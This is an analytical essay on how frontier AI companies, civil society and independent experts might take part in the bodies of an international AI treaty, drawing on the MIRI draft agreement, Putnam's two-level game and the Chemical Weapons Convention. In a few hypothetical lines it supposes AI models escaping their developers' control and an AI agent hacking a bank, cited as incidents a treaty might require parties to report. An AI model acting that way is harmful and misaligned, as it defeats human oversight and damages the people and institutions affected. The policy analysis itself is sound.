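# Industry and civil society participation in the institutions of an AI treaty

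## What treaty bodies do and where AI agreements stand

An AI treaty would be a legally binding agreement between states on how they develop, use or supervise artificial intelligence. Much of the interest in such a treaty concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. When states banned chemical weapons, and when they agreed to phase out ozone-depleting gases, they set up permanent institutions to work out detailed rules and monitor compliance. An AI treaty would probably need similar institutions, and its negotiators would have to decide who besides governments could take part in them. Candidates include the companies whose models the treaty covers, organisations that claim to speak for the public, and technical specialists.

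Those choices affect the treaty's plausibility, which is how likely the states whose membership matters are to sign, ratify and begin to apply it. They also affect its durability, which is how well it keeps its essential parties and its obligations in force when interests or governments change. The two can conflict. For example, a promise of light inspection might win over a hesitant government but leave everyone else unable to tell whether that government complies. Such bargains are made mostly in the early phase, from the opening of negotiations to the treaty's first formal review.

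### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiation begins when a group of states agrees on a mandate. Delegates exchange drafts, often for years, and adopt a final text by consensus or by vote. The adopted text does not yet bind any state, and governments then sign it to show that they intend to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties.

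Ratification is the domestic act by which a signatory agrees to be bound. In many countries it needs a vote of the legislature, and in the United States the formal route requires approval by two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions in its text, usually a minimum number of ratifications. A state that has accepted the treaty's legal obligations is a party. Companies and charities cannot be parties, but the European Union sometimes can because its member states have transferred some of their powers to it.

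The EU took twenty months to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI after signing it, even though it already had its own AI law and had little to change. It signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened. The European Parliament later gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The member states' governments gave their approval on 21 April 2026 (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

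Negotiators also choose the threshold for entry into force, and a bad choice can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Several have not, so three decades later it is still not in force. If an AI treaty named the United States and China in the same way, it could not take effect without the two states that matter most, but either one could block it.

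### Who decides what

A treaty body is any organ that the treaty creates. Most large treaties have some version of the same four bodies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 illustrates them well.

| Treaty body | Who sits on it | What it decides | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of parties | Every party, normally with one vote each | General policy, the budget, elections to the council, the response to a serious breach | Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year |
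| Executive council | A smaller group of parties that the conference elects | Business between conferences, including suspected breaches | 41 states |
| Technical body | Specialists | Usually nothing final: it advises on methods, evidence and new science | Scientific Advisory Board, whose members serve as individuals |
| Secretariat | Permanent international staff | Day-to-day administration and, in some treaties, the conduct of inspections | Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors |

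Suppose one party to that convention suspects another of hiding a weapons plant and asks for an inspection at short notice. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so within twelve hours. Otherwise, the secretariat sends its team. The council then considers the inspectors' report, and the conference can suspend a party's rights under the convention. The treaty would be much weaker, even with the same four bodies, if the council needed a three-quarters vote to approve an inspection rather than to stop one.

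In an AI treaty, the work might be divided along similar lines. The conference would decide that models above some level of capability need testing before release. The technical body would recommend which tests to use and what scores should cause alarm. The secretariat would run or commission the tests as part of verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping the treaty. The council would deal with a bad result or a party that refused access. A company with no vote in any of these bodies could still have a lot of influence if its staff wrote the tests.

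Outsiders can take part in treaty bodies in several capacities. An observer may attend meetings, and often speak or submit papers, but may not vote. An industry council is a standing group of company representatives with a defined right to advise a treaty body. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as campaign groups, trade unions and professional bodies. An independent expert is a specialist who serves in a personal capacity and has no current employer or funder with a stake in the outcome. This definition excludes a safety researcher employed by a frontier developer, however candid, and a civil servant whose ministry is negotiating the text.

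### Why companies matter more than usual

Companies own the AI models, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned the nuclear warheads they negotiated over and employed most of the people who understood them. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. The research group Epoch AI decides which models count as notable, using criteria such as technical advance and wide use, and many of them are well short of the frontier. Industry's share of the most capable systems is close to total. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that companies held about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, up from roughly 40 per cent in 2019.

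The companies are also concentrated in very few countries. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A treaty that left out both countries would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

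Even governments with frontier developers in their own countries depend on those companies' cooperation. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The government's testing centre works through agreements with individual companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts at the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders could see little of how the laboratories manage risk internally, beyond what the laboratories choose to publish.

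This dependence has limits. The same discussion covered the US government's hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which had made other countries anxious about their access to American systems. A state can evidently keep a product off the market, but judging the product is harder without the maker's help. A treaty's inspectors would be in a weaker position than any national regulator because they would have no police and no territory.

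Company leaders have meanwhile gained a role in diplomacy without a treaty giving them one. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in June 2026. About two weeks later, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members that includes presidents as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Neither arrangement has legal power, but both offer access to political leaders that many smaller states would like to have.

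### The instruments that exist

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international agreement on AI for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that civil society groups attended. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that sixteen countries and the EU signed in the first year, including five countries from outside the organisation. The agreement takes effect three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In mid-June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU's ratification with no date of entry into force beside it.

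The convention constrains companies less than it constrains governments. Under Article 3, in the text that lagen.nu reproduces, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it declares for itself how it will do so. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought this opt-in design left the treaty "not especially legally binding" and that its exemption for national security weakened it further. He may understate the treaty's force, since a party's declaration is public and other parties can cite it to that party later. But the convention would affect a frontier developer only through whatever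 national law its home state chose to pass.

A UN General Assembly resolution set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states that first met in July 2026. Neither body can impose duties on states or companies. The panel's mandate lasts three years, and the Dialogue has authority to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

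The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative with its seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the agreement, describing WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions no limits on what members may build, no inspections, and no role for companies. "Intergovernmental" implies that only states are members, but WAICO could still admit companies as observers or advisers.

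Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed within weeks, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In early November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He said that China had been the first to ratify and that the organisation was still being set up, with practical help for developing countries as its main work.

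Participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They were right about the West but seem to have been wrong about Africa. *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026), which draws on Reuters, counted ten African countries among the original 29, along with Russia and Brazil. For a treaty designer, the membership may matter more than the thin content, because dozens of governments can now turn to a Chinese-led forum if they dislike the terms of a later agreement, which strengthens their bargaining position.

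Several political declarations on AI are not binding. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories after its June summit. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders signed in September, is more relevant to treaty design. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to consider founding a body that could write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once models pass certain levels of capability. These functions are similar to those of the treaty bodies described above. The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The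 original list included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan, but not the United States or China. Kazakhstan is also a founding member of WAICO and a partner in Pax Silica, so countries are not split into entirely separate blocs.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, tried to turn this interest into a negotiation on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage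 AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must also be accountable for them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines already are for their products.

A framework need not be a treaty. In that Security Council speech, covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres repeated his demand for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but did not use such language for AI risk in general. This makes the deadline more realistic, because states could adopt a set of voluntary standards by late 2027, whereas the EU alone took twenty months to ratify a finished text after signing it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the proposal forward. The only session of the Global Dialogue still scheduled falls halfway through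 the year he allowed.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's government welcomed the Bridgetown meeting and that its minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host, went further than Guterres. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary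 declaration on AI security, before they gain access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it.

Mottley and Macron both described ways for states to set terms for companies through contracts and market rules, without waiting for a treaty. A country as small as Barbados has little chance of imposing such terms alone, which is one reason for small states to want an international agreement. Large states are harder to bring in. At the Global Dialogue in July, the American delegation had argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good, according to The Next Web. Participants in the Brookings discussion that month doubted that the UN would produce much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving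 models that anyone can download.

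## Deciding what the treaty needs from companies, civil society and experts

Before negotiators argue over who gets a seat, they need to list the treaty's tasks and judge realistically which ones governments can handle with their own staff and legal powers. Six are hard for governments alone: getting technical information, writing workable rules, giving inspectors access to private premises, winning political consent at home, detecting violations, and convincing the public that the treaty works. A government that needs help with a task must still decide what the helper should get in return. For example, it can require a company to hand over records without giving the company a say in later decisions, and it can protect a whistleblower without inviting her to meetings.

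### Information, rules and access

Developers know more about their own models than anyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some people think this makes them better testers, because they know how to prompt a model to show everything it can do. An outsider who prompts it badly may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. But a company has a reason not to test its own product too thoroughly, so many researchers recommend outside testers. Several governments now have AI safety institutes that could do this work. However, the most intrusive tests require access to a model's inner workings, which an institute may get only for models built in its own country. Brazil, for example, might have to rely on an American institute's findings about an American model. Independent experts from other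 countries could make those findings easier to accept.

Setting rules requires the same kind of knowledge. Many proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but such limits go out of date as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the treaty is signed, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match one that would have needed nine times as many at signing. A technical body can adjust the limit only if it knows how fast methods are improving, and much of that knowledge is in unpublished company research. The engineers who have this knowledge work for companies that would usually prefer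 a higher limit, so the technical body also needs people who can check the engineers' claims.

Inspectors need to get into data centres, most of which belong to companies. National law can require companies to let them in. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. It is harder to settle what inspectors may see once they are inside. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, and the convention still has no formal inspections. Negotiators therefore have good reason to ask companies early in the process which secrets need protection and how inspections could avoid exposing them. Otherwise, a company that fears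 for its secrets may persuade its government to refuse inspections altogether.

### Consent at home

A government that signs a treaty still has to get it accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table, while legislators, ministries and interest groups sit at another and can reject the result. Putnam called all the deals that would win enough support at home the "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

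A small win-set helps a negotiator bargain, because she can truthfully say that her legislature would reject any further concession. But it also makes failure more likely. The talks may collapse, or a government may make a promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to repeal it.

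Putnam expected groups that face concentrated costs or benefits to have special influence over ratification. Frontier developers fit that description well, because a treaty that lowered the risk of catastrophe would benefit almost everyone a little, while most of its costs would fall on a few rich companies. If negotiators talk to those companies early, they can learn which terms would turn them into determined opponents, and may also find something to trade.

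At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output in exchange for President Jimmy Carter's promise to end controls on American oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other governments were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. The deal gave that minority something new to offer the doubters. In return for inspections, an AI treaty might similarly offer developers a single set of safety tests that every party recognises, which no government could offer by itself.

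Disagreement within an industry can also help a negotiator. In Putnam's example, 45 per cent of constituents would accept only deal A, another 45 per cent would accept only deal B, and the other 10 per cent would accept either. Each deal has 55 per cent support, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other side prefers. This assumes that a simple majority is enough, and both deals would fail under the US Senate's two-thirds rule.

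Consultation can backfire too. Putnam notes that political controversy tends to activate groups that have little to lose if talks fail, as seems to have happened over the Panama Canal. He says this is why most professional diplomats value secrecy. Leaders also have other ways of winning consent. *The Ratification Premium* describes research on how even democratic leaders get round domestic constraints by cutting deals with other elites. A president could privately win over the heads of three or four AI companies without giving them any place in the treaty. That might be enough for ratification, but promises made in private would not bind the next president or the companies' next chief executives.

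The theory also has critics. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011), for instance, challenges it with archival evidence. The theory is still useful outside democracies, since ratification in Putnam's sense need not involve a vote. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In China, the groups that matter would be inside the party and the state, and consulting Western companies or campaigners would reveal little about what those groups would accept.

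### Detecting violations and earning public trust

States sometimes let civil society groups into treaty bodies because they expect to benefit. Kal Raustiala, a legal scholar, argued in *States, NGOs, and International Environmental Institutions* (1997) that the participation of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) improves states' ability to regulate globally and does not undermine their sovereignty. NGOs give advice that ministries would otherwise have to pay for, watch whether other governments keep their promises, and warn delegations about terms that would cause trouble at home. In *The Role of NGOs in International Treaty-Making* (2011), Raustiala found that states still largely controlled what NGOs could do.

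The benefit may be smaller for AI than for the environment, because a campaign group can sample a river but cannot see what the chips in a data centre are computing. It can find some of the data centres, because public satellite images show the transmission lines that the largest sites would need.

People with inside knowledge have revealed more. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a group that wanted to bring down the Iranian government, exposed its hidden nuclear work. International inspectors then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A treaty body can accept tips from partisan sources as long as it has the power to check them.

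Detecting a breach matters less if nobody acts on it, and a treaty body usually has no police. In *Why Comply?*, Dai (2005) argues that part of the pressure to comply comes from within each country. A treaty creates winners and losers at home, and in Dai's model a government's decision to comply reflects the electoral weight of those groups. If the winners learn of a breach and have enough votes, they can punish the government at the polls. Publishing inspection results may therefore do more for compliance than giving a campaign group a seat, because the winners can't respond to a breach they don't know about.

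Groups that stand to lose from a treaty can organise too. Stephen Chaudoin raised this objection to theories of pro-compliance groups, as the international politics blog Duck of Minerva (2013) reported. Dai's *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) similarly concludes that whether democracy improves compliance depends on the competing groups and their political strength. This is a problem for an AI treaty because the companies that stand to lose have money, lobbyists and a clear goal, while the people who would benefit are mostly unaware of one another. The mechanism also depends on elections, so it would put more pressure on the American government than on the Chinese one, a difference American senators would probably notice.

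According to *NGO Monitoring and the Legitimacy of International Cooperation (2012)*, outside monitors also give citizens credible evidence that governments are cooperating, and they help governments commit to one another. In exchange, governments accept that the monitors will expose them if they fail to comply. A government that doubts it can comply therefore has a reason to keep monitors out, and other parties should ask why a government wants to exclude them.

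### The case for states alone

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 had a commission made up only of American and Soviet, later Russian, officials. It met in private and decided by consensus, and the two countries resolved disputes over the treaty through the commission and other diplomatic channels. Four arguments favour a similar arrangement for AI.

Involving companies and civil society could slow a council's decisions and make secrets harder to protect. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three hours. A council that had to wait for an advisory group to meet could miss a whole training run of that size. Intelligence agencies are also unlikely to share satellite images or intercepted messages in front of company staff and campaigners, and a company representative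 might learn a rival's secrets or find out that an inspection was coming.

Agreement also becomes harder with each additional actor whose consent the treaty requires. Observers have no formal veto, but a company that hears a confidential proposal as an observer can get friendly legislators to block it.

The last argument is the strongest. If a treaty restricts a company's main activity, the company has a duty to its shareholders to weaken the treaty. Its staff may care about safety, but the company still loses money while the restriction lasts. Governments have conflicts of interest too, since they want the tax revenue and military advantages that AI can bring, but they at least have other interests to weigh against those.

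### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement would ban training AI models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a level that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025.

Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body. The council appoints the technical body's director and can dismiss them. The council must be unanimous to act, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director can change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Council members may invite other parties to their discussions. Article III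 gives no seat to companies, civil society or independent experts, and under Article XIV only parties are entitled to an invitation to the three-yearly review conferences. *MIRI's Summary* of May 2026 says that the council might never grow beyond its first two members.

Elsewhere, the draft involves people outside government a great deal. Under Article VII, data-centre operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and the technical body can rerun the work to check. Article VIII lets researchers and organisations ask which research is banned and request changes to those limits, which is the closest the draft comes to giving them a say. Under Article IX, officials may interview researchers, and American and Chinese auditors may work inside high-risk organisations. Article X bans retaliation against whistleblowers, overrides their non-disclosure agreements and offers them and their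 families asylum.

As preparation, the appendices also call for confidential information-sharing between AI companies and governments, a public-private partnership to develop chips with built-in monitoring, and programmes, possibly run by NGOs, to train experts. Chip makers' sales records would help to locate existing chips. Companies that expected the agreement could install monitoring equipment in advance, so inspectors would only need to verify it.

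The draft relies on outsiders for most of the six tasks but lets them decide almost nothing. That is consistent, given how much most developers would lose. But the design has two weaknesses that outsiders could help with. One is that short-notice inspections need the council's unanimous approval, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes three quarters of the council to stop an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country monitor the other with its own intelligence services. Several years of public suspicions about one of the two countries without a single inspection there would be a bad sign.

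The other weakness is in the whistleblower scheme. Article X promises to protect informants' identities, but it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre in China would have to hope that nothing in her report gave her away. She might reasonably prefer an independent group that could remove identifying details before passing the report on.

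### Proposals that bring others in from the start

Other designs give private bodies a larger role. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation that would set AI standards and certify whether states meet them. The organisation could be independent of governments, and is modelled partly on the International Organization for Standardization, which lets each country nominate a public or private body as its member. In another scheme, accredited private auditors would compete to test AI models. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty would give a network of national safety institutes the authority to pause development.

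Civil society has also helped create a treaty. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, Canada worked with a coalition of more than 350 NGOs from 23 countries on the 1997 convention banning landmines, and the participants called this a "full working partnership".

Supporters of state-only bodies can reply that states concluded the landmine treaty over American objections. But a landmine ban can save lives in the countries that accept it even if the United States stays out, while an AI treaty without the United States would not cover most of the world's leading developers. These supporters can also say that experts do not need seats, since a technical body can hire them.

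Supporters of wider participation can point out that bodies made up of two governments are fragile. Russia halted inspections under New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Observers could not have prevented this, since President Vladimir Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine. But the case shows that secrecy and having few parties with a veto are not enough to make a treaty last.

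They can also ask how a state-only treaty would win consent. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, after a near miss or a surge of public concern. That is plausible, and frightened senators might well ignore company lobbyists. But the lobbyists would still be there after the fear faded, so a treaty passed in a crisis would need supporters at home who kept paying attention. State-only designs tend to neglect this part of Dai's argument.

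### How the answer changes with the treaty

The case for giving developers a formal role is weakest under a halt on development, because the treaty would stop their main business. Governments would still need access to their records and buildings, and the cooperation of their staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to keep track of many of them. To reduce opposition, governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to monitored sites. Not every company would have the same interests. A cloud provider that could keep running existing models would want inspections to go smoothly, so its advice would be easier to trust. Whistleblowers and civil society matter most under a halt, because secret projects could be small and the public would have to support the restrictions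 for years, possibly decades.

A licensing regime lets companies continue if they meet certain conditions, so it needs their cooperation for every new model. One approach is the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer presents evidence that its model stays below an agreed level of risk. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether governments should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. A developer gains by disclosing little if the burden is on governments, but has a reason to disclose more if the burden is its own, although it will still choose the most flattering evidence. Independent experts are especially important under licensing because the science of testing is immature and regulators will have to make judgement calls. Frequent contact between regulators and companies also makes capture more likely,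 where the regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Companies can advise on how to run a test, but should have no part in deciding whether their own models pass.

An agreement to report incidents would require much less. Parties might have to tell one another when a model helped with a serious cyberattack or escaped its developer's control. Companies could keep building models and would have less reason to fight ratification, just as the chemical industry came to support a treaty that did not threaten its main business. The agreement would depend on candour, and companies would report less if they expected punishment for every report, so they should help design the reporting forms and confidentiality rules. But the developer of a model that anyone can download may never hear how people misuse it, while victims and outside security researchers might. The case for admitting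 only states is weakest for this kind of agreement, though officials would still need a private channel for incidents that reveal a weakness other attackers could exploit.

| Task | Who can help most | What to ask of them | Where the need is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical information | Companies, with independent experts to check them | Records, test results and access to models | Licensing |
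| Workable rules | Independent experts and company engineers | Advice on limits, definitions and test methods | Licensing |
| Access for inspectors | Data-centre owners and developers | Entry under national law, and early talks about trade secrets | A halt or licensing |
| Consent at home | Companies, trade unions and campaign groups | Early warning of terms that could prevent ratification | A halt |
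| Detecting violations | Whistleblowers, outside researchers and campaign groups | Tips that inspectors can check | A halt, or incident reporting for downloadable models |
| Public legitimacy | Civil society and independent experts | Public scrutiny of the treaty's results | A halt |

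## Working with companies while the treaty is negotiated

Chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the US Senate to approve it. Drug manufacturers objected to some of the inspections that diplomats were planning for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the entire plan. These cases are some evidence that an AI treaty will need the AI industry's support, although the drug companies had less to do with the 2001 decision than the contrast suggests, and AI resembles the chemical industry in only some respects.

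### How the chemical industry changed sides

In the 1960s, the American chemical industry lobbied for more spending on chemical weapons and against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. By 1990, firms were refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for its new nerve gas shells. The industry's reputation had suffered badly in between. Seven firms faced claims over the defoliant Agent Orange, which American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, and Monsanto's share of the settlement came to about $83 million. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people.

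States began discussing a full ban on chemical weapons in Geneva in the early 1970s, and specialists from industry took part informally long before their trade associations did. From 1974, the Pugwash movement, which brings scientists and officials together for private talks on arms control, held workshops on the subject and arranged visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2012) describes these meetings as a place to work on problems that were not yet ready for formal negotiation.

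*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) reports that the associations themselves got involved late, mainly because a treaty had seemed a distant prospect until about 1986. In August 1987, the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections that the inspected state could not refuse, which removed the biggest obstacle. Two months later, the board of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, announced its support for the treaty. The board also asked for protection of trade secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants, and warned that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions, and industry representatives began to meet the negotiators in Geneva.

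The largest of these meetings was held in Canberra in September 1989. Australia and the United States had proposed a conference about trade in the ingredients of chemical weapons. Many developing countries suspected that the real aim was to tighten export controls, which they saw as a way to deny them technology, and some might have boycotted it. In June, Australia changed the theme to support for the Geneva talks. Sixty-six states came, along with many company representatives.

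They discussed inspection procedures, trade secrets and the structure of the future organisation. The world's chemical industry also committed collectively, for the first time, to work with governments towards a global ban. Its statement called for free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals, which suited both exporters and developing countries. The associations promised to set up a permanent forum to advise negotiators, a forerunner of today's standing industry coordination group at the chemical weapons organisation. Trapp considers the support shown in Canberra critical to ratification in many countries. A similar conference on AI could easily run into the same trouble if poorer countries thought its purpose was to ration their access to chips.

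### Drafting the rules and trying them out

Industry representatives worked mainly on the details that would determine how much the Chemical Weapons Convention burdened their companies. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (International Council of Chemical Associations, or ICCA, 2008), the industry's account, mentions its contribution to the annex on confidential information. American companies also helped to develop the rules on "managed access", under which the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate which places and records the team may see. The state can protect secrets, for instance by covering equipment. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

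The treaty's thresholds kept most businesses out of its inspection system. Senator Joseph Biden gave the following figures for the United States at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Chemicals | Who has duties under the treaty | American facilities or firms |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemical weapons and their direct ingredients, with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
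| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other "discrete organic chemicals" | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 firms |

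Most firms in the last row only had to fill in a short annual form that company representatives had helped design. Oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics producers were exempt. These terms put little burden on most of the industry, but it did not get everything it had asked for in 1987. The final treaty allows inspectors into plants that make chemicals not on any of the three schedules. The 1989 draft had no separate regime for such plants.

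The Chemical Manufacturers Association also carried out seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997). Several governments ran their own trials. Trials show plant managers what outside inspectors can learn in a few days, and help negotiators find unworkable provisions in the draft. But the association's trials were designed to check that the safeguards against industrial espionage and unreasonable searches were strong. An industry has less reason to fund trials that test whether inspectors would catch a plant manager who was hiding something.

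The safeguards seem to have worked in the treaty's first years. In September 2000, an official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on seven American companies that had been inspected. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and those that reported their costs had spent between about $6,000 and $107,000. He pointed out that seven firms were a very small part of the eventual total (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001).

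### The fight in the US Senate

By 1997, the United States had signed the convention but not ratified it. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the convention and devoted a hearing on 15 April to the harm he thought it would do to business.

Much of the argument was about how many of the affected companies the Chemical Manufacturers Association represented. Helms said that it spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. The White House put the association's membership at 193 and the number of affected companies at under 2,000, of which about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. Even on the White House's figures, the association represented only about a tenth of the companies with duties under the treaty. However, according to another White House paper, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty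 reasonable and effective*, its members made up a large share of the 140 likely to be inspected. The association's position was therefore a good guide to what the most heavily burdened firms would accept, though not to what American business as a whole thought.

The main business witness against the treaty was Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher. He told the senators that compliance costs would amount to a new tax on up to 8,000 companies, including brewers and makers of ballpoint pen ink, and that inspections would expose American trade secrets to China and Iran. He also raised a constitutional problem. American courts grant a criminal search warrant only if there is probable cause to suspect a crime, but a state could demand a challenge inspection without giving its reasons. He argued that if the United States insisted on warrants, other countries would use that as an excuse to refuse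 inspections, and that if it did not, it would violate its citizens' rights.

Forbes also cited Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee the week before that large companies cope well with regulation and that this ability keeps smaller competitors out of the market. Helms had invited three more businessmen to the hearing: Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, Kevin Kearns of the United States Business and Industrial Council, and Wayne Spears, who owned a manufacturing company.

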